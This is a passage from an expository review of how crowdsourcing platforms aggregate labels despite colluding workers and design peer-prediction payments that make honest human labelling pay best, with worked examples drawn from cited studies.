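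Ma and Olshevsky prove exactly when this procedure recovers the honest workers' skills, whatever the corrupted entries are. Roughly, the network of workers who share tasks must be connected well enough that no part is joined to the rest by only a few links, and the number of links required grows with $F$. Even when every pair shares tasks, the condition can hold only if $F$ is less than a quarter of the crowd, so the guarantee does not cover three colluders in ten, although the step above handles them.

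For sparse random networks, the share of colluders that the method is guaranteed to tolerate shrinks very slowly as the crowd grows. Ma and Olshevsky calculate that it is about 16% for a crowd of ten billion people. They use a formula for the limit of very large crowds, so the figure is not a guarantee for any particular platform. They warn that on a sparse network without random assignment, the theorem may not guarantee protection against even a few adversaries.

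In tests on 17 public datasets with artificial adversaries added, the method did best on 16, and on several large ones it was the only method that could handle about half of the workers being corrupted. The exception was a dataset whose ordinary workers seemed unreliable. Without added adversaries, other methods did better on some of the datasets, so a platform could lose accuracy by using this one as a precaution.

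In the standard simulation setting, 60 ordinary workers each labelled about 4% of 1,600 tasks, while 20 adversaries, in groups that shared their answers, each labelled about 40%, so the adversaries supplied more than three-quarters of all labels. The method kept its error below 20% most of the time, while most other methods got over 60% of the labels wrong. It could handle up to 28 adversaries among 80 workers.

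However, the adversaries' shared answers were right only 30% of the time, so the method gave these workers negative skills and used their wrong answers as evidence for the correct labels. The result at 30% accuracy therefore owes much to information that the adversaries themselves supplied. When Ma and Olshevsky varied the adversaries' accuracy, the error was close to zero for groups that were always wrong or always right, and rose to about 35% for groups that were right half the time. A platform with only 2.4 ordinary labels per task would make many errors even if it removed such a group.

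### Penalising workers for conflicts

Jagabathula and colleagues rank workers by how often they disagree with others, without estimating their accuracy. They consider tasks with two options and ignore those on which everyone agrees. For each task, a worker's soft penalty is one divided by the number of workers who gave the same label, and these penalties are averaged over the worker's tasks. If five workers answer "yes" and two answer "no", each "yes" gets a penalty of 0.2 and each "no" gets 0.5. The platform removes the workers with the highest average penalties and then infers the labels with any standard method.

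The soft penalty rewards agreement, so colluders can lower their penalties by voting together. In the ten-worker example, the colluders receive about 0.17 each and the honest workers about 0.21. A platform that removed the three workers with the highest penalties would remove three honest ones.

The hard penalty gives a full penalty of 1 to one worker on each side of a disputed task. It chooses these workers to spread the total as evenly as possible over the crowd, then adds up each worker's penalties. This exposes a small group that labels many tasks.

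Suppose 500 honest workers, who never err, each label ten of 1,000 tasks, so that every task gets five correct labels. Six colluders give the wrong answer to every task. They make up just over 1% of the crowd but outvote the honest workers six to five each time. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that in such a case both majority voting and EM, started from the majority vote, get every label wrong. The soft penalty also favours the colluders, giving each of them 1/6 and each honest worker 1/5.

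The hard penalty gets all 1,000 labels right. If the platform has spread the tasks evenly, it can divide the honest side's 1,000 penalties among 500 workers, giving each of them two. The six colluders have to take about 167 each. On every task, the platform then accepts the label whose penalised worker has the lower total. Whatever strategy they use, six colluders can corrupt at most 24 of the 1,000 labels under this rule.

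That bound assumes that honest workers never make mistakes. Jagabathula and colleagues extend it to crowds in which some honest workers do, but the bound then grows with the number of those workers. They could not extend the analysis to the one-coin model. The hard penalty also works only if colluders label more than their share. In the ten-worker example, everyone labels every task, so the most even division gives all ten the same penalty and identifies nobody.

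The evidence on real labels comes from five public datasets and six inference methods. Removing up to ten workers with the hard penalty raised accuracy by an average of 9.8% in relative terms, or about 6.6 percentage points. Much of this gain comes from one method that did very badly on two of the datasets without the filter. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for the two most familiar methods.

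| Dataset | Majority vote | After removal | EM | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (RTE) | 91.9 | 92.5 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| Order of events | 93.9 | 94.4 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Relevance of documents (stage2) | 74.3 | 80.5 | 70.2 | 81.2 |
| Relevance of documents (task2) | 64.2 | 67.8 | 67.0 | 68.6 |
| Tweets | 69.6 | 73.3 | 71.2 | 71.7 |

These are the best results from removing between one and ten workers, and a platform without the true labels could not tell which number was best. Jagabathula and colleagues report that, across these numbers, the hard penalty matched or improved accuracy in 70% of cases, so it lowered accuracy in the other 30%. The datasets also have no confirmed colluders. Many of the removed workers gave nearly every task the same label or answered without regard to the truth, so the gains may come mainly from removing careless workers.

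### Why honest mistakes lower the limit

An honest majority is not always enough, because honest workers sometimes vote for the wrong label. Jagabathula and colleagues work out when the soft penalty can identify colluders who answer "yes" to everything. Let $q$ be the honest share of the crowd and $p$ the average accuracy of honest workers. A necessary condition is

$$qp > \tfrac12,$$

so correct honest votes must make up more than half of all votes. The colluders' share must therefore stay below $1-1/(2p)$:

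| Accuracy of honest workers | Largest share of colluders |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17% |
| 0.7 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 44% |
| 1.0 | 50% |

Meeting this condition may not be enough. If "yes" is the true label for most tasks, workers who always answer "yes" are usually right, so the soft penalty needs a larger honest majority to identify them.

Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, find the same threshold for a single yes-or-no question, where the platform has no record from which to learn who is reliable. The honest experts are all equally accurate, but their answers may depend on each other in any way. The adversaries know the truth and everyone's answers. Guo and Kong look for the rule that minimizes the worst-case extra loss relative to an observer who knows which experts are honest and how their answers are related.

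If $k$ of the experts are adversaries and their share is below a certain bound, the best rule is to discard $k$ "yes" answers and $k$ "no" answers and report the share of "yes" among the rest. With ten experts, two adversaries and seven "yes" answers, the rule discards two from each side and reports a probability of five in six. The bound depends on the experts' accuracy and on how common each answer is. When both answers are equally common and honest experts are equally good at recognising each, the bound is again $1-1/(2p)$.

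For experts with accuracy 0.7, the worst-case loss is 0.3 without adversaries and 0.4 when adversaries make up 20% of the group. At 29% it reaches 0.5, the same as a coin flip. Above 29%, the best rule is to ignore the experts and always give the same answer.

The ten-worker example, with 30% colluders and honest accuracy of 0.7, lies just past this threshold. The method of Kleindessner and Awasthi can still recover the true accuracies there, because it uses the same workers' answers on many tasks to identify which of them err independently. A platform that gets only a few answers from each worker is closer to the situation Guo and Kong describe.

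### Honest workers with full confusion matrices

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) drops the one-coin assumption and lets honest workers follow the full Dawid-Skene model. The colluders may coordinate in any way but see only the tasks, not the honest workers' answers.

If $\pi_k$ is the share of tasks with true label $k$, two honest workers agree with probability

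$$\sum_{k}\pi_k\sum_{l} C_i(k,l)\,C_j(k,l).$$

Each worker's confusion matrix has $K^2$ entries, so an honest worker's rates of agreement with everyone else are a weighted sum of $K^2$ basic patterns. These patterns are the same for all honest workers. This holds for agreement with colluders too, because colluders do not react to honest workers' answers. Only the rates of agreement among colluders can take any form.

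The method estimates the table of agreement rates, filling in the gaps for pairs who share no tasks. It then tries to write each worker's rates as a combination of other workers' rates, and splits the crowd into two groups so that combining the rates of others in the same group closely approximates each worker's own. To decide which group is honest, the platform must either assume the larger one is or know one worker it can trust. With a trusted worker, it could in principle recover from a colluding majority.

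The platform runs EM on the other group's answers to produce one combined answer per task. It adds this to the honest workers' answers as if it came from a single worker, so a colluding group gets one vote per task however large it is.

With $K$ answer options, the method needs more than $K^2$ honest workers whose behaviour differs: at least five for two options and more than 100 for ten. Traganitis and Giannakis leave a proof of its accuracy with limited data to future work.

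They tested it on simulated labels and on six real datasets with artificial colluders. Some colluders gave the same wrong answer on the tasks they wanted to corrupt and the true answer on the rest. On the real datasets, these colluders corrupted 90% of tasks. Majority voting and Dawid-Skene lost accuracy with very few of them, while the method of Ma and Olshevsky held up better until about half of the crowd colluded. The new method was usually more accurate than all three, and with one trusted worker it remained the best of the methods compared when more than half of the crowd colluded. On some datasets, however, its accuracy dipped when only 10% of workers colluded, possibly because the clustering step handles groups of very unequal size poorly.

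A more realistic type of colluder gave shared wrong answers on the targeted tasks but made independent mistakes on the rest, like an honest worker. In the simulations, 60 workers each labelled about a fifth of 5,000 tasks with three options. When 30% of the workers colluded this way and corrupted a large share of the tasks, the method identified them accurately. When they corrupted only a small share, it put all the workers into one group and detected no colluders.

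## Paying workers for agreeing with each other

The methods so far take the workers' answers as given. A platform can also try to get better answers by changing what it pays for. A fixed price per label pays a worker who clicks at random as much as one who looks carefully, and the platform can't pay for correct labels because it doesn't know which ones are correct. It can instead base each worker's payment on how their report compares with that of a peer, another worker who labelled the same task. This is called peer prediction.

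An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no worker can expect to gain by switching alone. Peer prediction aims to make honesty an equilibrium, so that a worker who expects everyone else to answer honestly earns the most by doing the same. Other equilibria may exist, and some may pay better than honesty.

### A flat payment for agreement

The simplest scheme pays two workers a fixed amount if their answers match. Von Ahn and Dabbish used this idea in a computer game in 2004, as Lehmann (2024) recounts in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment schemes. Two players see the same image and score if they describe it with the same word. To make collusion harder, the game bans some words and pairs players at random for each image.

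Suppose the true label is "positive" on 80% of tasks, and workers err independently and are right 90% of the time. Two honest workers agree on 82% of tasks (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A worker who says "positive" without looking, while everyone else is honest, agrees with a peer on only 74%, so honesty is an equilibrium. But if all workers say "positive" without looking, they agree on every task, so they earn more than honest workers and do less work. This is also an equilibrium, because a worker who alone began to report negatives would agree with the others less often.

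When more than 90% of tasks are positive, honesty is no longer an equilibrium. A worker sees a negative either because the task is negative and they are right, or because it is positive and they are wrong. If exactly 90% of tasks are positive, the two cases are equally likely (0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1). Above 90%, the task is probably positive despite what the worker saw, and an honest peer will probably say so. With 95% positives, an honest peer says "positive" 64% of the time when the worker has seen a negative, so the worker gains by reporting "positive" even if everyone else is honest.

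Workers who know more than their peers have a similar reason to withhold what they know. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because few others will know the species. Lehmann cites *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (2014) for the result that such schemes can at best elicit what is common knowledge among the players. This is a serious drawback for a platform that wants to benefit from its best workers.

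### Scoring the prediction that a report implies

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) found a way to stop workers from hiding rare answers. They designed it for online reviews, where a buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one. Their method treats each report as a prediction of the peer's report and pays according to the prediction's accuracy.

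In the example with 95% positives, a worker who sees a positive should expect an honest peer to say "positive" with probability 0.895. A worker who sees a negative should expect it with probability 0.643. The platform calculates these figures from the frequency of each label and the workers' accuracy, so the worker only has to report a label. Let $q_r$ be the probability that goes with report $r$, and let $z$ be 1 if the peer says "positive" and 0 otherwise. One suitable payment is

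$$1-(z-q_r)^2.$$

This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that people expect to earn the most when the prediction matches what they believe. It gives these payments:

| Worker's report | Implied chance that the peer says "positive" | Payment if the peer says "positive" | Payment if the peer says "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 89.5% | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Negative | 64.3% | 0.87 | 0.59 |

A worker who sees a negative can expect a payment of 0.77 for reporting it and 0.71 for reporting a positive instead. The peer will still probably say "positive", but the payment for "negative" already accounts for that. Miller and colleagues prove that such payments exist whenever different observations lead to different expectations about the peer's report, which is almost always true.

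The incentive to look at the task can be very small, though. With these payments, a worker who always says "positive" among honest peers earns 0.878 per task on average, and one who looks and reports honestly earns 0.887. If the payments are in dollars, looking adds less than a cent per task. Miller and colleagues propose multiplying all the payments by a constant until the gain makes up for the effort. The platform can then subtract a fixed sum to lower the average, but workers' pay varies more, and some payments may be negative.

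The platform also needs to know how common each label is and how accurate the workers are, and the workers have to hold the same beliefs about both. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these figures from past ratings, but warn that people with extra information about their peers may still gain by misreporting. For example, a worker who recognises a grebe, and knows that most people take it for a duck, may gain by labelling it a duck.

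Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces*, raise a more general objection. Workers see evidence richer than a label and apply some threshold to turn it into one. Suppose a worker's evidence favours "negative" by 2 to 1. With 95% positives and peers who are right 90% of the time, the worker should expect a peer to say "positive" with probability 0.82. That is closer to 0.895 than to 0.643, so "positive" pays better. With the payments in the table, reporting "negative" pays better only when the evidence favours it by more than about 3.7 to 1, so weaker evidence for the rare label goes unreported.

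### Honesty as one equilibrium among several

The workers can still earn more by all reporting "positive", which pays each of them 0.99 per task, compared with 0.89 for honest work. No worker gains by deviating alone, because reporting "negative" would earn only 0.87. The scoring rule rewards honesty when peers are honest, but it cannot detect whether a peer looked at the task.

Miller and colleagues recognised that workers could collude, and proposed charging each worker the amount of another worker's payment, so that all payments sum to zero and the crowd as a whole cannot profit from coordination. Honest workers and workers who all say "positive" would both earn nothing on average from the scheme. But looking at a task takes time, so those who answer without looking are still better off. Another proposal is to pick each worker's peer at random after the reports are in. This makes it harder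 for two people to arrange a match, but it does nothing against a crowd in which everybody gives the same answer.

Workers can agree on a strategy before they see the task, such as always saying "positive", and follow it without sharing information about individual tasks. They can also look at the task first, share what they saw and then choose their reports together. The three friends who discuss every task do this, and a flat payment for agreement rewards them because their answers always match.

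The damage to the labels also differs. If everyone always says "positive", the answers contain no information about the task, whereas the friends' joint answer may be quite accurate.

It is also harder to use payments to prevent workers from coordinating after they see the task. Jurca and Faltings showed that there are always several equilibria in this case, even if workers cannot pay each other. According to Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Jurca and Faltings left open whether honesty could be made the best-paid equilibrium.

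### Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium

Kong and colleagues deal with workers who choose a strategy beforehand. They accept that several equilibria will exist and try to make honesty pay more than the others. For tasks with two options, they show that ordinary peer prediction has between seven and nine equilibria. In their example, customers report whether a restaurant satisfied them. Besides honesty, the equilibria include always reporting a good meal, always reporting a bad one, and reporting at random, with a 59% chance of reporting a good meal. In another equilibrium, customers report every good meal honestly but also describe about 6% of bad meals as good.

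Their solution starts with a new set of payments, under which honesty earns workers more than any other equilibrium in which their reports are not all the same. For some crowds, workers get nothing if they disagree, 1 if they agree on the rarer answer, and a smaller amount if they agree on the more common one. A crowd that always gave the rarer answer would earn the maximum, so Kong and colleagues fine each worker whenever all the *other* workers give the same answer. A worker's own report doesn't affect whether they are fined, so the fine changes how much each equilibrium pays but not which strategies are equilibria.

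The fine works only if honest workers are seldom unanimous. Under the earlier payments with 95% positives, if six workers label each task and the fine is 0.30, an honest worker's five peers all agree on 59% of tasks. This lowers the honest worker's average payment to 0.71. Always saying "positive" now pays 0.69, so the fine has made it less profitable than honesty. But if all six workers ignore the task and say "positive" at random 77% of the time, they are rarely unanimous and earn 0.73 each, which is also an equilibrium.

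A larger crowd reduces this problem. With 30 honest workers, a worker's 29 peers would be unanimous on only about 5% of tasks. Kong and colleagues calculate that 30 workers are enough for payments to make honesty best in one example they consider fairly unfavourable, and note that no payments can do this with only two workers. The commercial platform described earlier buys six labels per task.

Their guarantee also requires that the platform know the probabilities in advance, that seeing an answer make a worker expect it more from others, and that a worker's expectations not depend on who the peer is. Finally, one answer must be more common than the other. If both were equally common, a crowd that swapped the two labels on every task would produce reports with the same statistics as honest ones, and would earn the same. The Dawid-Skene model has the same symmetry under swapped labels.

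Swapping is harder to rule out if the platform does not know the probabilities. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, for a large class of payment rules, there is then always some relabelling of the answers that pays workers at least as much as honesty if they all report truthfully under the new labels. This is a smaller problem in practice than workers who don't look at the tasks, because relabelling saves no effort and a few tasks with known labels would reveal it.

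### The trick-or-treat experiment

None of this matters much if real workers never find the better-paid equilibria. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested whether they do on Mechanical Turk, with nearly 2,000 people in the main experiment. Each group of players visited one of two houses, chosen with equal probability. Both houses gave out M&M's or gummy bears, but one gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%. Each player secretly received one candy and reported its kind to a clown, who paid the players according to how their reports compared.

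Players stayed in the same group of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They could not talk, but they saw a summary of the other players' earlier reports. Each received $1.00 plus a bonus of $0.10 to $1.50, equal to their average payment per round. The researchers explained the rules with a tutorial and a quiz, and stressed that players could claim to have either candy.

The researchers tried four payment rules. With three players, each player's pay depended on one peer's report. With four players, it depended on all the others' reports, which let the researchers make it unprofitable for everyone to give the same answer.

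| Payment rule | Expected pay if all are honest | Pay if all give the same answer | Games that reached an uninformative equilibrium | Games that reached the honest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, M&M's pay more | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | about 46% on M&M's | about 5% or fewer |
| Three players, both candies pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% |
| Four players, same answer not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | under 5% on a three-to-one split, 11% on random answers | none |
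| Four players, same answer pays little | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | none |

Results under the first two rules show that people can find a better-paid equilibrium without talking. When M&M's paid the most, the share of games in which everyone reported M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. When both candies paid the same, players tended to settle on gummy bears, which were slightly more common, and some said in the exit survey that they did this deliberately.

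The fourth rule is the closest to what Kong and colleagues recommend, since honesty paid more than three times as much as everyone giving the same answer. Players avoided the badly paid equilibrium, but no game reached the honest one, even though it paid the most.

This rule also had a loophole that comparing equilibria would not reveal. If three players reported M&M's and the fourth reported gummy bears, the three earned $1.50 each and the fourth earned $0.10, an average of $1.15. This is not an equilibrium, because the fourth player would gain five cents by switching. But a group that took turns as the fourth player could earn more than twice as much as honest players. This would be hard to arrange for strangers who cannot talk, but not for workers who know each other.

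Another 411 people played alone for a fixed $0.90 per round. Two-thirds reported truthfully in every round, although lying would not have reduced their pay. Under three of the four peer-prediction rules, Gao and colleagues classed only about 15% to 20% of players as truthful throughout. (They give no comparable figure for the rule under which both candies paid the same.) They conclude that peer prediction may do harm where honesty takes no more effort than strategic play.

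That condition limits how far the result applies to labelling. Players saw their candy without effort, whereas a worker has to study a photograph before reporting anything. Fixed pay therefore gives workers a reason to skip studying the photograph, even though it gives players no reason to lie about a candy. The players on fixed pay also played alone and saw nobody else's reports, so pay was not the only difference between them and the others. Kong and colleagues add that the researchers told players only what each outcome paid, and that a real platform would encourage people to be truthful.

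### Whether workers would find the better-paid equilibrium

According to Gao and colleagues, Miller and colleagues expected honesty to be the natural choice because raters have few chances to communicate and many prefer to be honest. The experiment is evidence against the first reason, but it made coordination unusually easy because players met the same partners every round and could watch them settle on an answer. A platform that pairs workers at random and hides their reports would remove both advantages. However, "always say positive" is simple enough to spread through a forum post, and well over half of the Mechanical Turk workers in the survey by Yin and colleagues used a forum. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) notes that experimenters disagree about whether the choice of equilibrium is a problem in practice, but describes the evidence that it matters as compelling.

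Later trials have given more encouraging results, though few test collusion. Garcin and Faltings (2014) ran live opinion polls in *Swissnoise* and found that peer prediction could perform about as well as prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes.

The best answer to the objection about effort is a trial by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, which Lehmann reviews. Participants had to guess which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the true one, and could do extra unpaid work to draw a marble from the true box. One group received a flat fee, another bet on their peers' answers, and a third bet on the correct answer. The group betting on peers did more extra work than the flat-fee group but less than the group betting on the correct answer, and people who did more work guessed better. The researchers fully explained the payments without hinting that honesty was best. However, a very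 similar scheme had no effect on truthfulness in a separate study.

Karger and colleagues ran a larger trial, also in Lehmann's review, with 1,284 people and ten forecasting tasks. They told one group that they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of a team of proven forecasters. This group was significantly more accurate than people on fixed pay, and almost as accurate as people paid according to the real outcomes. But the proven forecasters were separate from the participants, and their pay depended on the real outcomes. The participants could not agree on an answer with them in advance, so they had no opportunity for the collusion that ordinary peer prediction allows.

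In many other trials, the researchers did not explain the payments and told people only that honest answers would earn the most. Lehmann finds that this message reliably improves accuracy. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who had to donate gave away 44% of their earnings. Among people who only had to say what they would give, the figure was 77%, but it fell to 47% for those who had also been told that honesty paid best. This supports the view that encouragement matters, but it does not show that the payment rule itself works.

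Lehmann also thinks the message could be deceptive, because honesty earns the most only if the other workers are honest and the scheme's assumptions hold. Workers who discover that another strategy pays better may stop trusting what the platform tells them.

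## Payment rules that compare answers across tasks

Workers who all say "positive" without looking agree on every task, so a rule that considers one task at a time pays them well. Most workers label many tasks, so a rule can also compare their answers across tasks. Workers who always say "positive" agree as often on different tasks as on the same task, while honest workers agree more often on the same task. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) uses this difference in a payment rule for tasks with two options.

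The platform pays a worker for agreeing with a peer on a task they share, and subtracts their agreement on two different tasks. If workers $a$ and $b$ both labelled task 1, $a$ also labelled task 2 and $b$ also labelled task 3, each gets

$$\mathbf{1}[x_{a1}=x_{b1}] \;-\; \mathbf{1}[x_{a2}=x_{b3}],$$

where each term is 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose both options are equally common and honest workers are right 80% of the time. Their answers match on 68% of shared tasks (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and on 50% of pairs of different tasks, so they earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 per task on average. Workers who always say "positive" earn 1 − 1 = 0. Workers who each flip their own coin also earn nothing on average, even if the coins are biased.

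More generally, if a share $\pi$ of tasks is positive, honest workers with accuracies $p_a$ and $p_b$ can expect

$$2\pi(1-\pi)(2p_a-1)(2p_b-1).$$

(The formula printed in the paper is half as large, but this one follows from the paper's definitions.) The platform can make the payment without knowing any of these numbers. It only has to assume that workers who look at the task are right more than half the time.

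This removes the incentive, created by a flat payment for agreement, to hide a rare label. If 95% of tasks are positive and workers are right 90% of the time, honest workers earn 0.06 per task and those who always say "positive" earn nothing. Workers also earn more by reporting the rare label when their evidence for it is weak. If a worker's evidence favours "negative" by 2 to 1, a peer will say "positive" on that task with probability 0.82, compared with 0.86 on an average task. "Negative" therefore pays slightly better, even though the peer is still more likely to say "positive".

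Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honest work is an equilibrium even if workers differ in accuracy and can put effort into only some tasks. They also prove that no other equilibrium pays more, as long as workers have no reason to treat one task differently from another. Always saying "positive" remains an equilibrium, but it now pays nothing. It stops being an equilibrium if each worker has any chance of being compared with someone who always answers honestly.

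### Labels that workers often confuse

With more than two labels, paying only for exact matches can reward workers for merging labels. Suppose half of the photographs show dogs, which everyone recognises, and the rest show monkeys or apes, which workers often confuse. Each worker says "dog" half the time, and "monkey" and "ape" a quarter of the time each. Two workers both say "monkey" on 15% of tasks and both say "ape" on another 15%, while on 20% one says "monkey" and the other says "ape". Honest workers earn 0.425 under the rule above. If they agree to say "monkey" for both animals, they always match on shared tasks and earn 0.50.

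*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* fixes this with a rule called correlated agreement. For each pair of labels $k$ and $l$, it compares how often two honest workers give those labels to the same task with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\Delta_{kl} = P(x_a=k,\;x_b=l) - P(x_a=k)\,P(x_b=l).$$

Two labels count as a match, $S(k,l)=1$, whenever $\Delta_{kl}$ is positive, and otherwise $S(k,l)=0$. The payment is then

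$$S(x_{a1},x_{b1}) - S(x_{a2},x_{b3}).$$

In the example, "monkey" and "ape" count as a match because they occur together more often than they would by chance. Honest workers now earn 0.50, so they gain nothing by merging the labels.

The proof uses the fact that two workers' expected payment is the sum of some of the entries $\Delta_{kl}$, whatever strategies they use. Honest workers collect every positive entry and no negative one, so no other pair of strategies can earn more. A worker who always gives the same label collects whole rows or columns of the table, which each sum to zero, so the expected payment is zero.

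Informed truthfulness guarantees that no combination of strategies pays more than honesty and that an uninformative strategy pays strictly less. However, other informative strategies may pay just as much as honesty. For example, workers who label every ape a monkey may lose no pay, even though the platform can no longer tell apes from monkeys.

Such overlaps between labels are common. The researchers studied 325,523 grades that students on 17 online courses had given each other's work, covering 104 questions. Paying only for exact matches works best when one person's label makes a peer less likely to give any other label. This held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more, because when one student gives two points, a peer becomes more likely to give three.

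Correlated agreement needs only two workers and three tasks if the platform has a table of which labels go together. Otherwise, the platform can estimate the table from half of the tasks and use it to pay for the other half. Workers cannot profit by distorting the estimate, because honest answers scored with the true table already earn the maximum. But the guarantee that honest answers earn the most becomes approximate, and the number of tasks required grows as $n^3/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the number of labels and $\varepsilon$ is the largest gain from dishonesty that the platform will tolerate.

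### The determinant rule

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a rule with an exact guarantee that needs few tasks and no knowledge of the labels. The platform splits the tasks that two workers share into two parts. For each part, it makes a table, $M_1$ or $M_2$, that counts how often worker $i$ gave each label while worker $j$ gave each label. The payment to worker $i$ is

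$$\sum_{j\neq i}\det(M_1^{ij})\,\det(M_2^{ij}).$$

With two options, A and B, the determinant is the number of tasks on which both workers said A times the number on which both said B, minus the number on which the first said A and the second said B times the number on which the reverse happened. If a worker always says A, one row of the table contains only zeros, so the determinant is zero. If the two workers' labels are unrelated, the determinant is zero on average.

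A worker's expected payment for comparison with each peer is proportional to the squared determinant of the table of joint probabilities of their reported labels. If the worker alters their labels before reporting them, the determinant is multiplied by a factor that depends only on the alteration. Flipping a random 10% of labels multiplies the determinant by 0.8 and the expected payment by 0.64. The worker avoids a loss only by reporting honestly or relabelling consistently, such as swapping A and B throughout.

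The shrinking doesn't depend on what the peer does, so the rule has a second guarantee, dominant truthfulness, which means that honesty maximises a worker's expected payment whatever strategies the others use. If the worker expects at least one peer with related information to be honest, honesty pays strictly more than any other strategy except consistent relabelling. Kong's rule is also informed truthful. Dominant truthfulness doesn't guarantee this, because under some dominantly truthful rules workers can earn more by all switching to another strategy than by all being honest.

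| Rule | Labels | What the platform must know | Tasks needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | Two | Workers beat chance | Three, one of them shared | No equilibrium pays more than honesty |
| Correlated agreement | Any number | Which labels go together | Three, one of them shared | Informed truthful |
| Correlated agreement, estimated | Any number | Nothing | Grows with $n^3/\varepsilon^2$ | Approximately informed truthful |
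| Determinant | Any number, $C$ | Nothing | $2C$, all shared | Informed and dominantly truthful |

The determinant rule needs two workers to share four tasks when there are two answer options, and 20 when there are ten. On the commercial platform described earlier, an average pair would share about five tasks, which is too few even for three options. The payments are also very noisy when tasks are scarce. With four tasks, two equally common options and workers who are right 80% of the time, an honest worker's payment from comparison with a given peer is 0 in 92% of cases, 1 in about 6% and −1 in about 2%, for an average of 0.03.

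*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) finds that if one worker sees finer distinctions than the other, say five grades rather than three, no rule of this kind that uses a finite number of tasks can be dominantly truthful and still make both workers' average payments depend on their answers.

### A pattern that beats all three rules

These guarantees mean that workers cannot earn more than honest workers by agreeing beforehand on any method of turning what they see into labels. But the proofs assume that each worker uses the same method for every task.

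Liu and Chen (2017), in *Sequential Peer Prediction*, give a simple example of what happens otherwise. Workers agree to give one label to odd-numbered tasks and the other to even-numbered ones. They match on every shared task, and on about half of all pairs of different tasks, so under the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh they earn

$$1.00 - 0.50 = 0.50.$$

Honest workers with accuracy 0.8 earn 0.18. The colluders earn what two honest workers would earn if they were always right, so the rule, like EM, treats perfect agreement as perfect accuracy. Correlated agreement pays the same because it is identical to the earlier rule when there are two options and workers are more accurate than chance.

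The determinant rule does even worse. If the labels are coded as 1 and 0 and the two parts contain tasks 1 and 2 and tasks 3 and 4, the payment simplifies to

$$(x_{a1}-x_{a2})(x_{b1}-x_{b2})(x_{a3}-x_{a4})(x_{b3}-x_{b4}).$$

Two workers who both answer 1, 0, 1, 0 always earn 1, about 30 times the 0.03 that honest workers earn on average. This pattern is an equilibrium under all three rules, because a worker who alone abandons it stops matching the others.

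The odd-even pattern is harder for a few honest workers to disrupt than "always say positive". If everyone else follows the pattern, a worker who switches to honest answers earns something only when compared with an honest peer. Under the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh, switching raises the payment of a worker with accuracy 0.8 only if at least about 74% of the peers are honest.

Colluders who can communicate while they work don't need a numbering. The three colluders in the ten-worker example share a coin flip on each task. If the platform picks peers at random, the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh pays each colluder 0.11 per task on average and each honest worker 0.05. The determinant rule squares the dependence between workers, so under it the colluders earn about 13 times as much as the honest workers. Kong's guarantee doesn't cover this case because it requires workers to finish their tasks without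 communicating.

### Shuffling the tasks

A platform can block the odd-even pattern by randomly shuffling and renumbering the tasks for each worker. A task that is odd-numbered for one colluder is then even-numbered for another about half the time. The two colluders match on half of their shared tasks and earn 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* proves a general version of this. If the task order is random, workers who change strategy from one position to the next earn the same on average as they would by using a blend of those strategies on every task. Assuming that workers treat every task alike therefore loses no generality.

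Liu and Chen also recommend giving workers different sets of tasks. For example, four workers could label tasks {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 4} and {3, 4}. Every task then gets two labels, and any two workers who share a task each have another task that the other doesn't, which is used for the subtraction. Random assignment makes it harder for two colluders to get the same task. Dasgupta and Ghosh rely on workers not knowing who their peers are.

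The proof about random order applies only to rules whose expected payment is a linear function of how often pairs of labels occur. The determinant rule multiplies these frequencies together, so Kong has to assume that workers treat all tasks alike, and argues that this is reasonable when the order is random. Shuffling also reduces the odd-even pattern's average payment to zero under this rule, but that doesn't prove it does the same for every other pattern.

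Kong's stronger guarantee depends heavily on this assumption. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) proves that, for two options, honesty remains the best response to dishonest peers as long as each peer uses the same strategy on every task. Even a slight difference between a peer's strategies on two tasks makes a worker deviate from honesty.

Under the four-task formula, a worker can gain by misreporting if a peer treats the tasks differently. Suppose the peer reports 1 slightly more often on task 3 than on task 4, whatever they see. A worker who sees the same label on both tasks earns nothing by reporting it, because the third factor is then zero. If the worker has honestly reported different labels on the first two tasks, reporting 1 on task 3 and 0 on task 4 gives them a positive expected payment.

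*Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026) studies the determinant rule without this assumption. A worker can look at all the tasks before choosing any labels, so each label can depend on everything the worker has seen. In the four-task case, this freedom doesn't help a worker whose peer is honest. The peer's expected factors have the same signs as the differences the worker sees, so the worker earns the most by reporting those differences honestly. The freedom helps only when the peer is also dishonest, as in the odd-even pattern.

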